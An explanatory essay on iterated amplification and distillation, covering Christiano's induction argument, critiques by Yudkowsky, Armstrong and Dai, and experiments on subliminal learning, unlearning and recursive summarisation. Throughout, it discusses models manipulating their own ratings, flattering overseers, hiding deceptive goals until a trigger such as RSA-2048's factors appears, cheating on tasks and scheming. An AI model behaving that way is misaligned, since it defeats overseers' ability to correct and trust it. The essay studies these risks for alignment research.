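The more basic objection, raised by one commenter on Christiano's proposal, is that three identical agents aren't independent and so can't usefully check each other. Another commenter noted that voting raises the failure rate on questions where the model usually fails. If each copy fails 60% of the time, for example, a majority of three independent copies fails about 65% of the time. Work on jury theorems, which study when a majority is more reliable than its members, confirms that both independence and individual accuracy matter. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) cites a proof that the voters must be right more than half the time on average, along with results that limit how closely their votes may be correlated.

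Christiano's model of failure avoids the objection by assuming that each copy is either good on every input or bad, and that chance decides which. A trained model that always misreads one type of log file doesn't fit this assumption, and three copies of it would all misread the file. Christiano treats such input-dependent failures as a separate problem called security amplification. Reliability amplification therefore helps with errors that vary from copy to copy, but the errors a model learns in training may often not vary in this way.

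The need for voting also depends on the distillation method. If the amplified system gives a disastrous answer 1% of the time, a perfect imitator will too. With reinforcement learning, an overseer who fails 1% of the time shifts the average rating by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A disastrous answer therefore still scores badly, and the model learns to avoid it.

### Answers that confirm themselves

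A model that helps produce its own ratings could also learn to influence them. Christiano warned in 2017 of "unattractive equilibria" in which the model manipulates the reward and the manipulated reward favours manipulation.

Suppose every plan the model proposes for defending the network is bad, and H rates each plan with the help of other copies of the model. The copies report that the plan is sound, so H gives it a high rating, and training makes similar plans more likely. "Is this plan sound?" is also a training question, and H rates the answers to it with the help of still more copies, which also say the plan is sound. A copy that warned that the plan was bad would get a low rating because the others would contradict it. Training therefore corrects neither the plans nor the reports about them.

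Wrong answers can reinforce each other without any manipulation. In the shortest-route task, H guards against this by sometimes trying random neighbours. If every candidate came from the model, and the model consistently proposed one bad route, H might never try a better one.

Christiano's first remedy is for H to sometimes work without A. Suppose a manipulative answer scores 1.0 when the copies help with the rating and 0 when H works alone, while an honest answer scores 0.8 either way. If H works alone in 10% of cases, manipulation averages 0.9, which is still more than honesty. Honesty scores higher on average once H works alone more than 20% of the time. But H can rate answers alone only when the questions are easy.

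The other remedy is for H to consult an old copy of A, a method developers also use to stabilise self-play training. The current model can't change the old copy's advice, so learning to give misleading advice no longer raises its own ratings straight away. But the old copy may already give misleading advice, and the developers will eventually replace it with a newer one. Christiano observed that both remedies bring back some of the structure of separate rounds, though perhaps with less computation.

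### What separating the steps achieves

In a comment on Hubinger's 2019 proposal, *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*, Rohin Shah asked why it still needed the other steps if it trained the model during amplification. He believed the steps were separate so that amplification could "not involve ML at all", which would let developers avoid the problems of bootstrapping.

Taken literally, the explanation fits only a first round in which H works alone, because in later rounds H consults A[n], a machine-learning model. But A[n] is frozen, so amplification involves no training. Developers can collect 10,000 answers from Amplify(H, A[n]), store them in a file and train A[n+1] on it. The file stays the same as A[n+1] changes, so distillation is ordinary supervised learning. If distillation uses ratings instead, the frozen A[n] helps H produce them, and A[n+1] can't alter A[n]'s advice.

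Separation removes feedback within a round. It also means H never has to rely on a half-trained assistant, provided that each round of training finishes properly. But the file still contains A[n]'s mistakes. If A[n] overlooks a certain kind of attack and H doesn't notice, A[n+1] learns to overlook it and then becomes H's assistant. Although A[n+1] is a different model and isn't training on its own outputs, the sequence of models as a whole is still bootstrapping.

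The two-state example shows that this inheritance can be enough to cause divergence. Each update in the example can be treated as a complete round. The learner freezes w at 1, fits the target of 1.8 exactly, and starts the next round from 1.8. Every round has a fixed target and trains successfully, but w still grows without limit. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that taking targets from a frozen copy only slows the divergence in this example.

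The calculation that ended at 73% also applies to separate rounds with frozen assistants. Separating the rounds helps against such errors by giving people a chance to stop and test A[n] before H relies on it. This is useful for questions whose answers people can check, but much less useful for other questions. Self-confirming ratings can also survive across separate rounds. If A[n] favours flattering answers, A[n+1] will learn to flatter and will then help to rate its successor.

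Shah's explanation is therefore right about what happens during a round but too optimistic about what happens between rounds. Christiano did write that merging the models into one complicates the analysis and creates the risk of manipulated rewards, but his main reason for the structure is that it divides the problem of training an aligned AI into two that look easier, amplification and distillation. He still expects at least one of them to contain almost all of the difficulty.

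## Why separate steps were thought to keep the model aligned

Dividing the problem into amplification and distillation lets Christiano argue for alignment by induction. If the starting point is aligned and each step preserves alignment, then every model in the sequence is aligned, though an aligned model can still make honest mistakes.

The argument, which Christiano set out in March 2017, has three premises:

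- H is aligned.
- If an aligned overseer trains a faster, weaker model, and the training works properly, the model is aligned too.
- If H works with an aligned model, and the amplification works properly, Amplify(H, A) is aligned and more capable than the model alone.

The distillation premise implies that H can train an aligned A[0], and the amplification premise implies that Amplify(H, A[0]) is also aligned. Amplify(H, A[0]) can therefore train an aligned A[1], and the same reasoning applies to any number of further rounds.

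For distillation to work properly, Christiano required a reward that captures what the overseer wants, and robustness, which means that the model stays aligned on inputs unlike those in training, even if it becomes incompetent on them. He considered robustness the largest technical uncertainty in the scheme. He also wrote that nobody had yet formalised his claims and that a complete formalisation might not be possible. Even so, he put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually work at perhaps as high as 50%.

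### A fixed overseer and a throttled learner

While developers train A[n+1], its overseer, Amplify(H, A[n]), is frozen and should be more capable than A[n+1]. Christiano needs the overseer to be more capable because it has to recognise harmful side effects that a weaker judge would miss. He also wants it to see how the trainee reached its answer, which he calls informed oversight. For instance, a second model that shares the trainee's weights could explain the answer, but an overseer weaker than the trainee might not understand the explanation.

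Separate steps also let developers raise capability gradually. Some ways of learning a reward might work only while the trainee is weaker than its overseer. Developers would then have to throttle the learning algorithm to keep the trainee weaker. Suppose A[n] scores 50 on some scale of ability and Amplify(H, A[n]) scores 60. The developers train A[n+1], test it at intervals and stop when it reaches 58. Amplification then produces an overseer that scores 70, and the next trainee can safely go up to 68.

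A single, continuously trained model has no such stopping points. It helps to oversee itself, so the limit on its ability has to rise as it improves. H may also need time to learn how to use a better assistant. If the model jumped from 58 to 75 while H could still get only 70 out of the team, the model would be more capable than its overseer, perhaps before anyone had measured either of them. Christiano thought that if the method depended on throttling, this would be a more serious problem for the single-model version than the risk of the model manipulating its own ratings.

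### Whether H is aligned

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who debated the scheme with Christiano in writing, was willing to call Christiano reasonably aligned. He worried more about how many such people the method would need. He estimated that weeding out untrustworthy imitators might take millions of samples, each recording a day of human thought, and he thought even 100 trustworthy people would be very hard to find. Christiano expected to need far fewer samples, and didn't think that needing a million people would make the method unworkable.

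In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Stuart Armstrong described two ways that even a well-meaning H could cause trouble. An H who distrusts the people who will oversee later, more powerful models might ask the assistants for wording that would sway those people, and distillation would then train the next model to manipulate. H might also value friendship without ever defining it, leaving the system to fill in the details more or less at random.

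Wei Dai replied to Armstrong that the model is supposed to learn corrigibility, a disposition to help the user and keep the user in control, rather than H's values. A model that learned corrigibility slightly imperfectly might still let people correct it, whereas one with slightly wrong values might resist. Dai warned that this advantage might not be real. It also disappears if H is a fanatic who doesn't want anyone else to be in control.

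### Aligned parts and misaligned wholes

Yudkowsky's main objection to the amplification premise was that a system made of aligned parts can be misaligned. A thousand decent people could follow rules for moving symbols around and together run a computer program that none of them understood, and their decency would have no influence on what the program did.

Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that requires knowledge of calculus. He considered a tree of workers who each start out knowing only arithmetic, can get as far as algebra, and stop after one day. He couldn't see how they would invent the technique unless they were blindly executing a program more intelligent than themselves. In that case, nothing about the workers would make the program aligned.

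Christiano agreed that aligned parts aren't enough. He argued that misalignment must come from a process inside the system that optimises for something people don't want. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing one, and repeat. His disagreement with Yudkowsky was then about whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them up, without resorting to a blind search. Christiano hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which the two expected different results.

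His answer preserves the induction but restricts how H may work. In the network example, H can combine reports on the servers and routers and understand the resulting plan. H could also generate 10,000 firewall configurations and keep the one that other copies of H rate highest. That search might find a better configuration, or one that merely looks better to the raters. The amplification premise covers only the first method, and every copy of H would have to use only that method.

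Armstrong raised a different objection, that "aligned" may not keep the same meaning as a system becomes more powerful. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can only sort messages, but it might not be if it could also influence who sends them. Let T[n] be the tasks that A[n] performs and P[n] the policies available to it. Developers might show that A[n+1] is aligned on the old tasks T[n] with the old policies P[n]. But they intend to use it on T[n+1] with P[n+1], and A[n]'s good behaviour is little evidence that A[n+1] will be aligned there.

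He thinks splitting tasks makes this worse, because an assistant with one small piece may lack the context to judge side effects. A driver who runs over a pigeon on the way to an important meeting has usually done little harm, but the harm would be much greater if the bird were the last male passenger pigeon. Giving every assistant the full context would defeat the purpose of splitting the task.

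In a related exchange, Christiano explained that by "aligned" he meant an agent doing its best to do what people want, on every input and at whatever level of ability it has. This definition isn't tied to particular tasks, so it can stay the same from one round to the next. If an agent chose goals for a more powerful successor, and people could see that those goals were against their interests, the agent would have failed to do its best. When the critic replied that the agent might generalise catastrophically to new situations, Christiano called this the general problem of making machine learning reliable, which he thought could be handled separately.

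Christiano's definition is coherent, but the difficulty now lies in the distillation premise, which assumes that training is robust. A[n+1] would have to remain aligned on unfamiliar inputs, including the new tasks and powers of round n+1.

Armstrong also described how an ordinary habit could introduce the kind of optimisation that Christiano wants to exclude. Suppose H asks many copies of the model for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then favours whatever gets H to accept a plan fastest, so after several rounds the model could be extremely good at persuading H.

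### Failure rates in a long sequence

A proof by induction can take thousands of steps because each step is certain, but Christiano recognised that an agent might be aligned only with high probability, and that the probability of failure might grow exponentially over the rounds. If H makes 1,000 calls and one malicious reply is enough to corrupt the answer, a failure rate of one in a billion becomes one in a million after one round of amplification. If distillation copies the failures faithfully, the rate rises to one in a thousand after the second round and 63% after the third.

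His remedy was to strengthen the amplification premise to require that amplification keep the failure rate down as well as preserve good intentions. Reliability amplification uses votes to keep the failure rate down.

### Imperfect copies and imperfect judges

Yudkowsky found perfect imitation attractive because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would have no properties that the person lacks. Ordinary training can't guarantee this. Suppose an AI has to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test whether the program solves the cube, but much harder to confirm that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals.

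An imperfect imitation weakens the protection, to a degree that depends on the kind of imperfection. Yudkowsky would mostly trust a copy that behaved exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower, but not one that people simply couldn't tell from the original, because it could differ in every way that people can't detect. He also thought that exact imitation was harder than superior performance. For example, it is harder to build a Go program that scholars would mistake for the historical master Shusaku than one that would beat him. An AI that could imitate people exactly would therefore already be very powerful, and someone would have to align it before the scheme could start.

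Christiano agreed that the method couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He would rely on informed oversight to reveal hidden side effects, and on techniques that find situations where the model is likely to behave badly or show that it won't. If either proved impossible, he said, he would be largely convinced that he was "doomed". The distillation premise therefore depends heavily on the overseer being more capable than the trainee.

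But even a more capable overseer can have blind spots, and Dai's warning about long runs of reinforcement learning applies to them. If one answer in a million fools the amplified overseer, the chance of sampling at least one such answer is 0.1% after 1,000 samples, 63% after a million and over 99.99% after ten million. Freezing the overseer doesn't help, because the trainee can keep probing the same blind spots for as long as training lasts.

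Dai asked whether quantilisation might help. A quantiliser picks at random from the highest-rated fraction of answers, say the top 1%, instead of taking the highest-rated one. If one answer in a million fools the judge and all such answers reach the top 1%, the chance of picking one is only 1 in 10,000. However, a typical answer from the top 1% is worse than the best honest answer.

William_S suggested two other possibilities. The judge could use more computation on each new answer as training continues, which would work if a judge with enough computation could recognize any misleading answer. Or the judge could be strict enough to exclude the bad answers, even if it also rejected many good ones. He admitted that nobody had yet shown either would work.

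The distillation premise can fail even if every rating is correct. Hubinger, who studied this problem at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano, was concerned about models that search internally for ways to achieve an objective the developers didn't choose. A model whose objective is to protect the network and one whose objective is to keep the security dashboard free of alarms might give identical answers during training, but they would behave very differently if they gained control of the dashboard.

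Such a model might be deceptive and behave well only until training ends. Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. Developers can't test the model on those factors because they don't know them, but someone may publish them while the model is in use.

Hubinger worked out how little reassurance good behaviour in training provides. If a model has behaved acceptably n times, and every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one unacceptable action in the next m uses is

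m / (m + n + 1)

After a million good answers, the risk over the next 10,000 is about 1%, and over the next million it is 50%. The formula also assumes that the model can't tell training from use, but the model waiting for the factors of RSA-2048 can. Hubinger's proposed remedy again relies on a stronger overseer. The amplified system would search the model for descriptions of dangerous inputs, such as "an input containing the factors of RSA-2048", without having to produce the inputs. He expected this to require much better tools for seeing inside models.

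### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 directly test part of the distillation premise. Researchers give a teacher model a known trait, train a student on the teacher's outputs, and check whether the student acquires the trait. In the best-known experiment, Alex Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the researchers had filtered out any references to owls. They called the effect subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect on seven further tasks.

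Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. They trained students on 10,000 number sequences written by a teacher given a prompt such as "You love cats". The prompt shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, and training on the numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When they removed that direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Preferences for some animals, such as raccoons and frogs, didn't transfer at all. For these animals, adding the corresponding direction to an untrained copy of the student didn't change its preferences either.

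The effect may be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on the size of the low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights that developers often train in place of the whole network. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole network, and it also depended on the prompt. Before training, one student named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training, it did so 50.4% of the time with the system prompt it had seen during training, but 12.9% of the time with an empty prompt.

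*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) contradicts part of this result. Tang, Anand and Paulo found transfer when they trained all of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students whose preference was stronger than any control's, and the typical increase among those students.

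| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A different starting point therefore greatly reduces the transfer but does not always prevent it, since the largest increase in the last row was 61.1 points. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer between different models. But this protection mostly vanished when Tang and colleagues had the student write the text and learn from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word. Teachers passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and transfer was not consistently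 stronger when the student and teacher came from the same model.

Misalignment can pass to a student in this way too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment transferred even when the teacher only scored words the student had chosen. The teacher largely determined which kinds of task the student became misaligned on, while the data affected how much misalignment the student inherited.

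These results are good news for the distillation premise only if the overseer is aligned, since the student may then inherit good dispositions that its training answers don't display. If A[n] has a hidden flaw, A[n+1] may acquire it even if H approves every training answer. None of these experiments put a person between the teacher and the student. In iterated amplification, H may write the final answers, which could weaken the transfer, but this protection would shrink if a human predictor or the model itself did most of the writing. Most of the evidence also concerns harmless preferences in small models, so it shows that hidden inheritance is possible but not how often a dangerous goal would survive distillation.

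*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tested what happens when distillation repeats. Each of ten generations started as a fresh copy of the same base model and trained on filtered numbers that the previous generation had produced. The original model's love of owls decayed slowly along the chain. A hidden trait therefore need not grow from round to round, but this chain had no amplification, and nobody selected answers that the trait might have helped produce.

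*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the most direct evidence for separate steps. When the teacher was the model being trained, repeated self-distillation on harmless data made the model comply with harmful requests much more often, without lowering its performance on unrelated tasks. When the researchers froze the teacher at its initial state and kept distilling the same 20 safe answers, compliance didn't rise. This supports freezing the overseer within a round. But the researchers never replaced the frozen teacher with a newer one, as iterated amplification would, so the comparison doesn't show that a series of frozen overseers would stay safe.

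### Choosing what to distil

Distillation can also fail to pass unwanted abilities to the student. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean by training the model to match the outputs of another model that had never seen Korean. The match was almost perfect, but the original model quickly relearned Korean when they trained it on Korean text. A student with random initial weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen it.

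The two students gave nearly the same answers before relearning, yet one of them still contained most of what it needed to understand Korean. Matching an aligned overseer's outputs may likewise leave an unwanted ability intact if A[n+1] starts from A[n]'s weights. A random start is safer in this respect but requires much more training. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a compromise, in which they partly overwrote the old weights with noise and then repaired the damage by distillation:

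new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to erase, and β sets the strength of the noise. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much computation. The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a larger existing model, where removing knowledge related to dangerous weapons also lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average.

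A love of owls transferred to the student but Korean did not, probably because learning a language takes far more information. English outputs contain almost none of that information, while a preference may require only a small shift in a model that already knows what owls are. If so, using a fresh student protects better against hidden abilities than against hidden motives.

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers how developers might deliberately distill a model's capabilities without its bad motives. Suppose reinforcement learning has made a model highly capable but also taught it to cheat on its tasks, and the developers fear that it is scheming against them. They could return to the earlier base model, which they trust more, and train it to imitate selected examples of the capable model's work. The reinforcement learning may have depended on tasks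 that invited cheating, but the developers can choose different tasks for the distillation and filter out any remaining cheating. Redwood expects this to cost far less than the original reinforcement learning, so developers could try it several times.

The same idea would suit the staged design, where developers can inspect and filter all the answers before A[n+1] learns from any of them. They could also question A[n+1] partway through training, when it might understand subtle sabotage in the answers but not yet have a motive to hide it.

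Redwood rates such techniques as only mildly to moderately promising. The filter may miss sabotage that is too subtle for people or their AI assistants to notice. The harmless answers may contain enough information about the original model for the student to develop a similar internal structure, and subliminal learning makes this harder to dismiss. Training may also tend to turn any sufficiently capable model into a schemer, in which case the distillation premise would fail however carefully the developers chose the data.

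## Merging the steps into one training run

Separate rounds make iterated amplification easier to analyse, but Christiano doubted that anyone would build it that way. In March 2017 he proposed replacing the sequence of models with a single agent, A, which trains while helping H decide how to reward it. H uses A's advice to rate a batch of A's answers. Training on the ratings makes A slightly better, and the improved A advises H on the next batch.

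A merged run still produces a sequence of agents. If A[t] is the agent after t updates, then A[t] helps oversee A[t+1], which starts from A[t]'s parameters instead of random ones. The personal assistant in Cotra's example reached A[2] in two rounds. A merged run with 100,000 updates would reach A[100,000], though each agent would be almost identical to the one before it.

Christiano expected a single training run to be more practical, partly because training N distinct agents would naively take N times as long as training one. Developers also usually keep improving a single model, and he said he would be surprised if a sequence of distinct agents worked out in practice.

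He still recommended analysing the staged form first. In a merged run, A might learn to manipulate its own ratings, and developers have no obvious way to keep it weaker than its overseer. The argument for alignment by induction also becomes harder to check, because developers can test every overseer before relying on it when there are five rounds, but when there are 100,000 they can test only a few and hope that nothing went wrong in between.

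A merged run also never restarts from a clean model. Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean showed that a model can keep a hidden ability when it starts from old weights. *Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* tested the opposite arrangement, in which each cycle trained a fresh copy of the same starting model on text from the previous cycle's model, so only the data carried forward. When the text consisted of free-form documents, a trait grew stronger over the cycles in 12 of 270 trials. A merged run carries the weights forward as well, so this result is little evidence that traits would rarely grow stronger in one.

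### Four processes at once

About a year and a half after proposing the merged version, Christiano tested it with Shlegeris and Amodei. The model learned by imitation instead of from ratings. Christiano and colleagues ran four processes in parallel:

1. Draw a question Q and let H answer it with A's help. Store the full transcript (Q, Q₁, a₁, …, Qₖ, aₖ, a), where aᵢ is A's answer to the subquestion Qᵢ and a is H's final answer.
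2. Train the human predictor, H′, on these transcripts, so that it learns which subquestions H would ask and what H would conclude from the answers.
3. Draw many more questions and let H′ answer them with A's help. Keep only each question and its final answer.
4. Train A to give the same final answers directly.

The third process is amplification and the fourth is distillation. Iteration doesn't need a separate process, because the third always uses a recent version of A. H takes part only in the first process, and H's decisions influence A through H′.

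Each question came with a body of facts, such as a list of all the connections in a network. A read all the facts, but H and H′ did not. When H needed a fact, it asked a "primitive question", such as whether two points are connected, and a lookup returned the correct answer. With the same arrangement, a person in a large organisation could direct the defence of a network without reading every log. Christiano and colleagues say the arrangement also made training about ten times faster, since A could process the facts once and then answer dozens of questions about them.

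A hard-coded program played the role of H in all five tasks. The table shows how it split full-size questions (in simplified form for the last two tasks) and how many times the experiment queried it.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given 64 definitions such as x = f(y, z)? | Look up the definition of x, ask for y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
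| Permutation powering | Where is x after k moves? | Ask about half the moves, twice | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to over all strings that fit a pattern such as 0··1··? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Union find | What is the label of the group that contains x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled point, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
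| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first point on the route, then for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |

The last two tasks, whose full procedures include guesses and checks, needed the most queries. This makes sense because H′ has to learn how H splits a question, not how to solve it.

### From two moves to sixty-three

The permutation task shows how the rounds blend together. Let σ be the rule that moves each item, so that σ^k(x) is the place of item x after k moves. H uses two identities:

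σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

To find where x is after 45 moves, H asks A where it is after 22, asks where an item in that place goes after 22 more, and looks up the last move. A can learn the answer for 22 moves only from its own answers for 11. Those depend on its answers for five, which depend on its answers for two. H can work out two moves with two lookups and no help from A.

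At the start of training, A answers at random. H′ soon learns to answer questions about two or three moves using lookups, which gives A correct answers to copy for those questions. The training data for 45 moves is still useless, because H′ is combining A's random guesses for 22 moves. A then learns the longer questions one range at a time, up to the fifth, which covers 32 to 63 moves.

The experiment drew questions from all five ranges throughout training, but A learned them in order because each range depended on the one below. OpenAI's announcement describes the method as a series of levels, in which the system trains on small subtasks before moving to larger ones, and in the permutation task these levels emerged from a single run without being scheduled.

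A always lags behind the amplified system it copies. Suppose A is right 96% of the time on questions with 16 to 31 moves. If its errors are independent, the amplified system will be right about 92% of the time on questions with 32 to 63 moves, because it needs two correct answers from A. A is still learning to imitate those answers, so it might be right only 88% of the time on the longer questions. If A then improves to 99% on the shorter questions, the answers it trains on for the longer ones will be about 98% accurate. In the experiment, both accuracies fell each time the permutations got larger, then recovered.

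### How it compared with ordinary training

Christiano and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers by ordinary supervised learning. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower than supervised learning. OpenAI said the aim was to match supervised learning with less information, not to beat it. Supervised learning used the correct answers from the start, whereas A had to build up its own.

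Iterated amplification used much less outside information than supervised learning. It made between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H per task, while supervised learning used tens of millions of labelled examples.

Most of this saving came from H′. The runs lasted 100,000 to 200,000 batches, each with 50 sets of facts and, by the end, 64 or 128 questions about each set. At full size, 100,000 batches of 50 × 64 questions make 320 million in total. The experiment used each question and answer about ten times, which leaves 32 million different ones. The true number for a run of that length is lower because the sets were smaller early on, but A clearly learned from millions of answers that H never saw. Each answer took three to ten calls to H′. If H had made those decisions itself, ten million answers would have taken 30 to 100 million queries, which is more work than labelling ten million examples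 directly.

Producing the training data took about as much computation as learning from it, which roughly doubled the total. Each answer took three to ten calls to both A and H′, and A then trained on that answer about ten times. Christiano and colleagues produced the data on a separate machine while A trained, so the runs took no longer.

### Distillation without a separate stage

In this experiment, distillation runs continuously rather than as a separate stage. A is still learning one set of answers when it helps to produce the next, so there is no A[1] that developers could test and approve before training A[2].

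The experiment did keep a trace of the separate models. A's sub-answers came from a copy whose parameters were an average over roughly the last 1,000 batches. The usual way to maintain such an average is to update it after every batch:

average ← 0.999 × average + 0.001 × current parameters

If one batch temporarily makes A worse at 22 moves, the average moves by only a thousandth of the change, and the targets for 45 moves barely shift. Early experiments suggested that averaging made training more stable, and it didn't noticeably slow learning. The averaged copy serves the same purpose as the frozen assistant in the staged design, but it keeps updating. A thousand batches was between 0.5% and 1% of a run, so the assistant stayed close behind the model it was training. This lag was long enough to smooth out the targets but too short for anyone to inspect the assistant.

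The choice of questions may also have contributed to the stability. For the permutation task, the number of moves was chosen by first picking one of the five ranges with equal probability and then picking a number within it. Halving a random number between 32 and 63 and rounding down gives a random number between 16 and 31, so the subquestions matched the training questions of the next range down almost perfectly. If the number of moves had been drawn evenly from 2 to 63, only 3% of the questions would have been about two or three moves, even though all the other questions depend on these.

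Real questions don't have such a convenient structure. Someone defending a network might ask a hundred questions about strategy and none about individual lines in a log file, even though every strategy depends on reading log files correctly.

Supervised learning also needed the gradual increase in size, or curriculum, but a curriculum may matter more when a model produces its own training data. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that trains repeatedly on its own outputs that pass a reward check. A better model produces more outputs that pass, which gives it more data for the next round, while a model that starts on problems it almost always fails would have very little to learn from. The paper proves that moving from easy to hard tasks gives better guarantees than a fixed mixture, under certain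 conditions on the starting model, the difficulty of the tasks and the number of samples. The reward check makes this setting easier than iterated amplification, where nothing outside the system filters out wrong answers.

### People in place of the program

The program that played H always split the same question by the same rules. People are less consistent, as Ought (2020) found in an experiment that used no machine learning. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotes, and a second expert added quotes that undermined them. Other participants each judged a single step of the argument without seeing the rest. The claim passed only if every step seemed valid.

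Before seeing any evidence, the participants did no better than chance. With the two-level arguments and the most favourable settings, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But Ought had chosen those settings after seeing the results, and a different choice lowered the overall accuracy from 69% to 55%. Participants disagreed widely about the same step, even when they saw the same evidence.

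Such disagreement would make H′ much harder to train. H′ had learned how to halve a number of moves after 7,000 queries to a consistent program. If people answered inconsistently, it would need many judgments of similar questions just to estimate the typical judgment. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to require far more data anyway, because their toy questions were easy to split and a realistic H′ might have to be a high-quality language model.

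*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) was the most ambitious attempt to apply these ideas to a real task. A team at OpenAI that included Christiano trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A fixed algorithm cut each book into short passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, until one summary remained. It learned first by imitating summaries written by human labellers, then by reinforcement learning from the labellers' comparisons of its own attempts. The labellers saw only the text that the model had to summarise at that step. Having them read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per data point.

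This experiment removed several of the 2018 simplifications. People supplied the training signal, the task was messy, and the model learned from a reward. But an algorithm still split up the task, so the experiment didn't test whether people can divide up hard problems or whether a model can learn to do this from them.

Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for it to have seen. Labellers gave over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7 and over 15% a score of 5, which human-written summaries sometimes received too. But on average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They often read like lists of events, and the scores for whole books were lower than those for any single step because mistakes built up from one step to the next.

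Some mistakes came from the splitting itself. The model saw only one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, in which a man asks for the heroine's hand, and reported a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. Ought's participants faced the same difficulty with a false claim that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "kids" and "brats", and only details scattered elsewhere in the review, such as one character's college degree, suggested that they were adults. The hard-coded H never had this problem, because where an item is after 22 moves doesn't depend on why someone asked.

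Wu and colleagues partly merged the steps. They first tried separate models for passages and for summaries of summaries, but a single model for every level worked better. They still trained it in stages, generating the lower summaries in advance, usually with their best model, and then training on the next step up. Once training had changed the model, its own lower summaries no longer looked like the ones it had learned to combine. Wu and colleagues suspected that this mismatch, along with accumulated mistakes, made the upper levels hard to train. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and one summary of those summaries did about as well as one trained on whole books. Among the largest models trained on whole books, the last was noticeably worse than the one before it.

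The 2018 design avoids part of this problem because A receives only the question and the facts, while H′ receives A's sub-answers and keeps training as they change. Wu and colleagues' model did the jobs of both A and H′, so each improvement in its summaries also changed the material it had to combine. They suggested generating the lower summaries during training, which would bring the design closer to a merged run, but left this for later work.

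The book-summarization experiment also left out the final distillation. The model never learned to summarize a whole book in one step, because GPT-3's context window held only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words). Skipping the intermediate summaries would have saved little anyway, since most of the computation went into processing the passages. The finished system still ran the whole tree for each book, so a reader could trace an isolated fact in the final summary back to a passage in the book.

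In a later experiment, people designed the splitting and kept improving it. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, looked for the steps at which a language-model program failed, then divided those steps further or gave them more context. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for describing the placebo in a clinical trial, from 53% to 70% for judging whether participants had stuck to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% for answering questions about research papers on language processing. These gains show that people can find useful ways to split some real questions. They came from improving the amplified system, and anyone using it still had to run the whole program.

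### One model that splits and answers

A language model can also take over splitting questions. Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, taught a small language model to add in two ways. In fast addition, it gives the answer directly. In slow addition, it adds the last digits and leaves a smaller problem. For 258 + 314, it adds 8 and 4, writes down 2, and leaves 25 + 31 + 1.

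A script, acting as H, supplied correct examples of both kinds for numbers of up to six digits. From seven digits on, the model produced all its own training data, including the examples of how to split a problem. In the 2018 experiment, by contrast, a hard-coded H supplied all the examples of splitting.

To solve a 12-digit problem, the model removed one digit and guessed the 11-digit sum, removed another and guessed the 10-digit sum, and so on for five guesses. The most common result became the model's answer. The model then solved the same problem with the two numbers swapped, and the program discarded both answers if they differed. Zhang and Parkes found that without such checks, mistakes in the training data multiplied within a few rounds, which they call "error avalanching".

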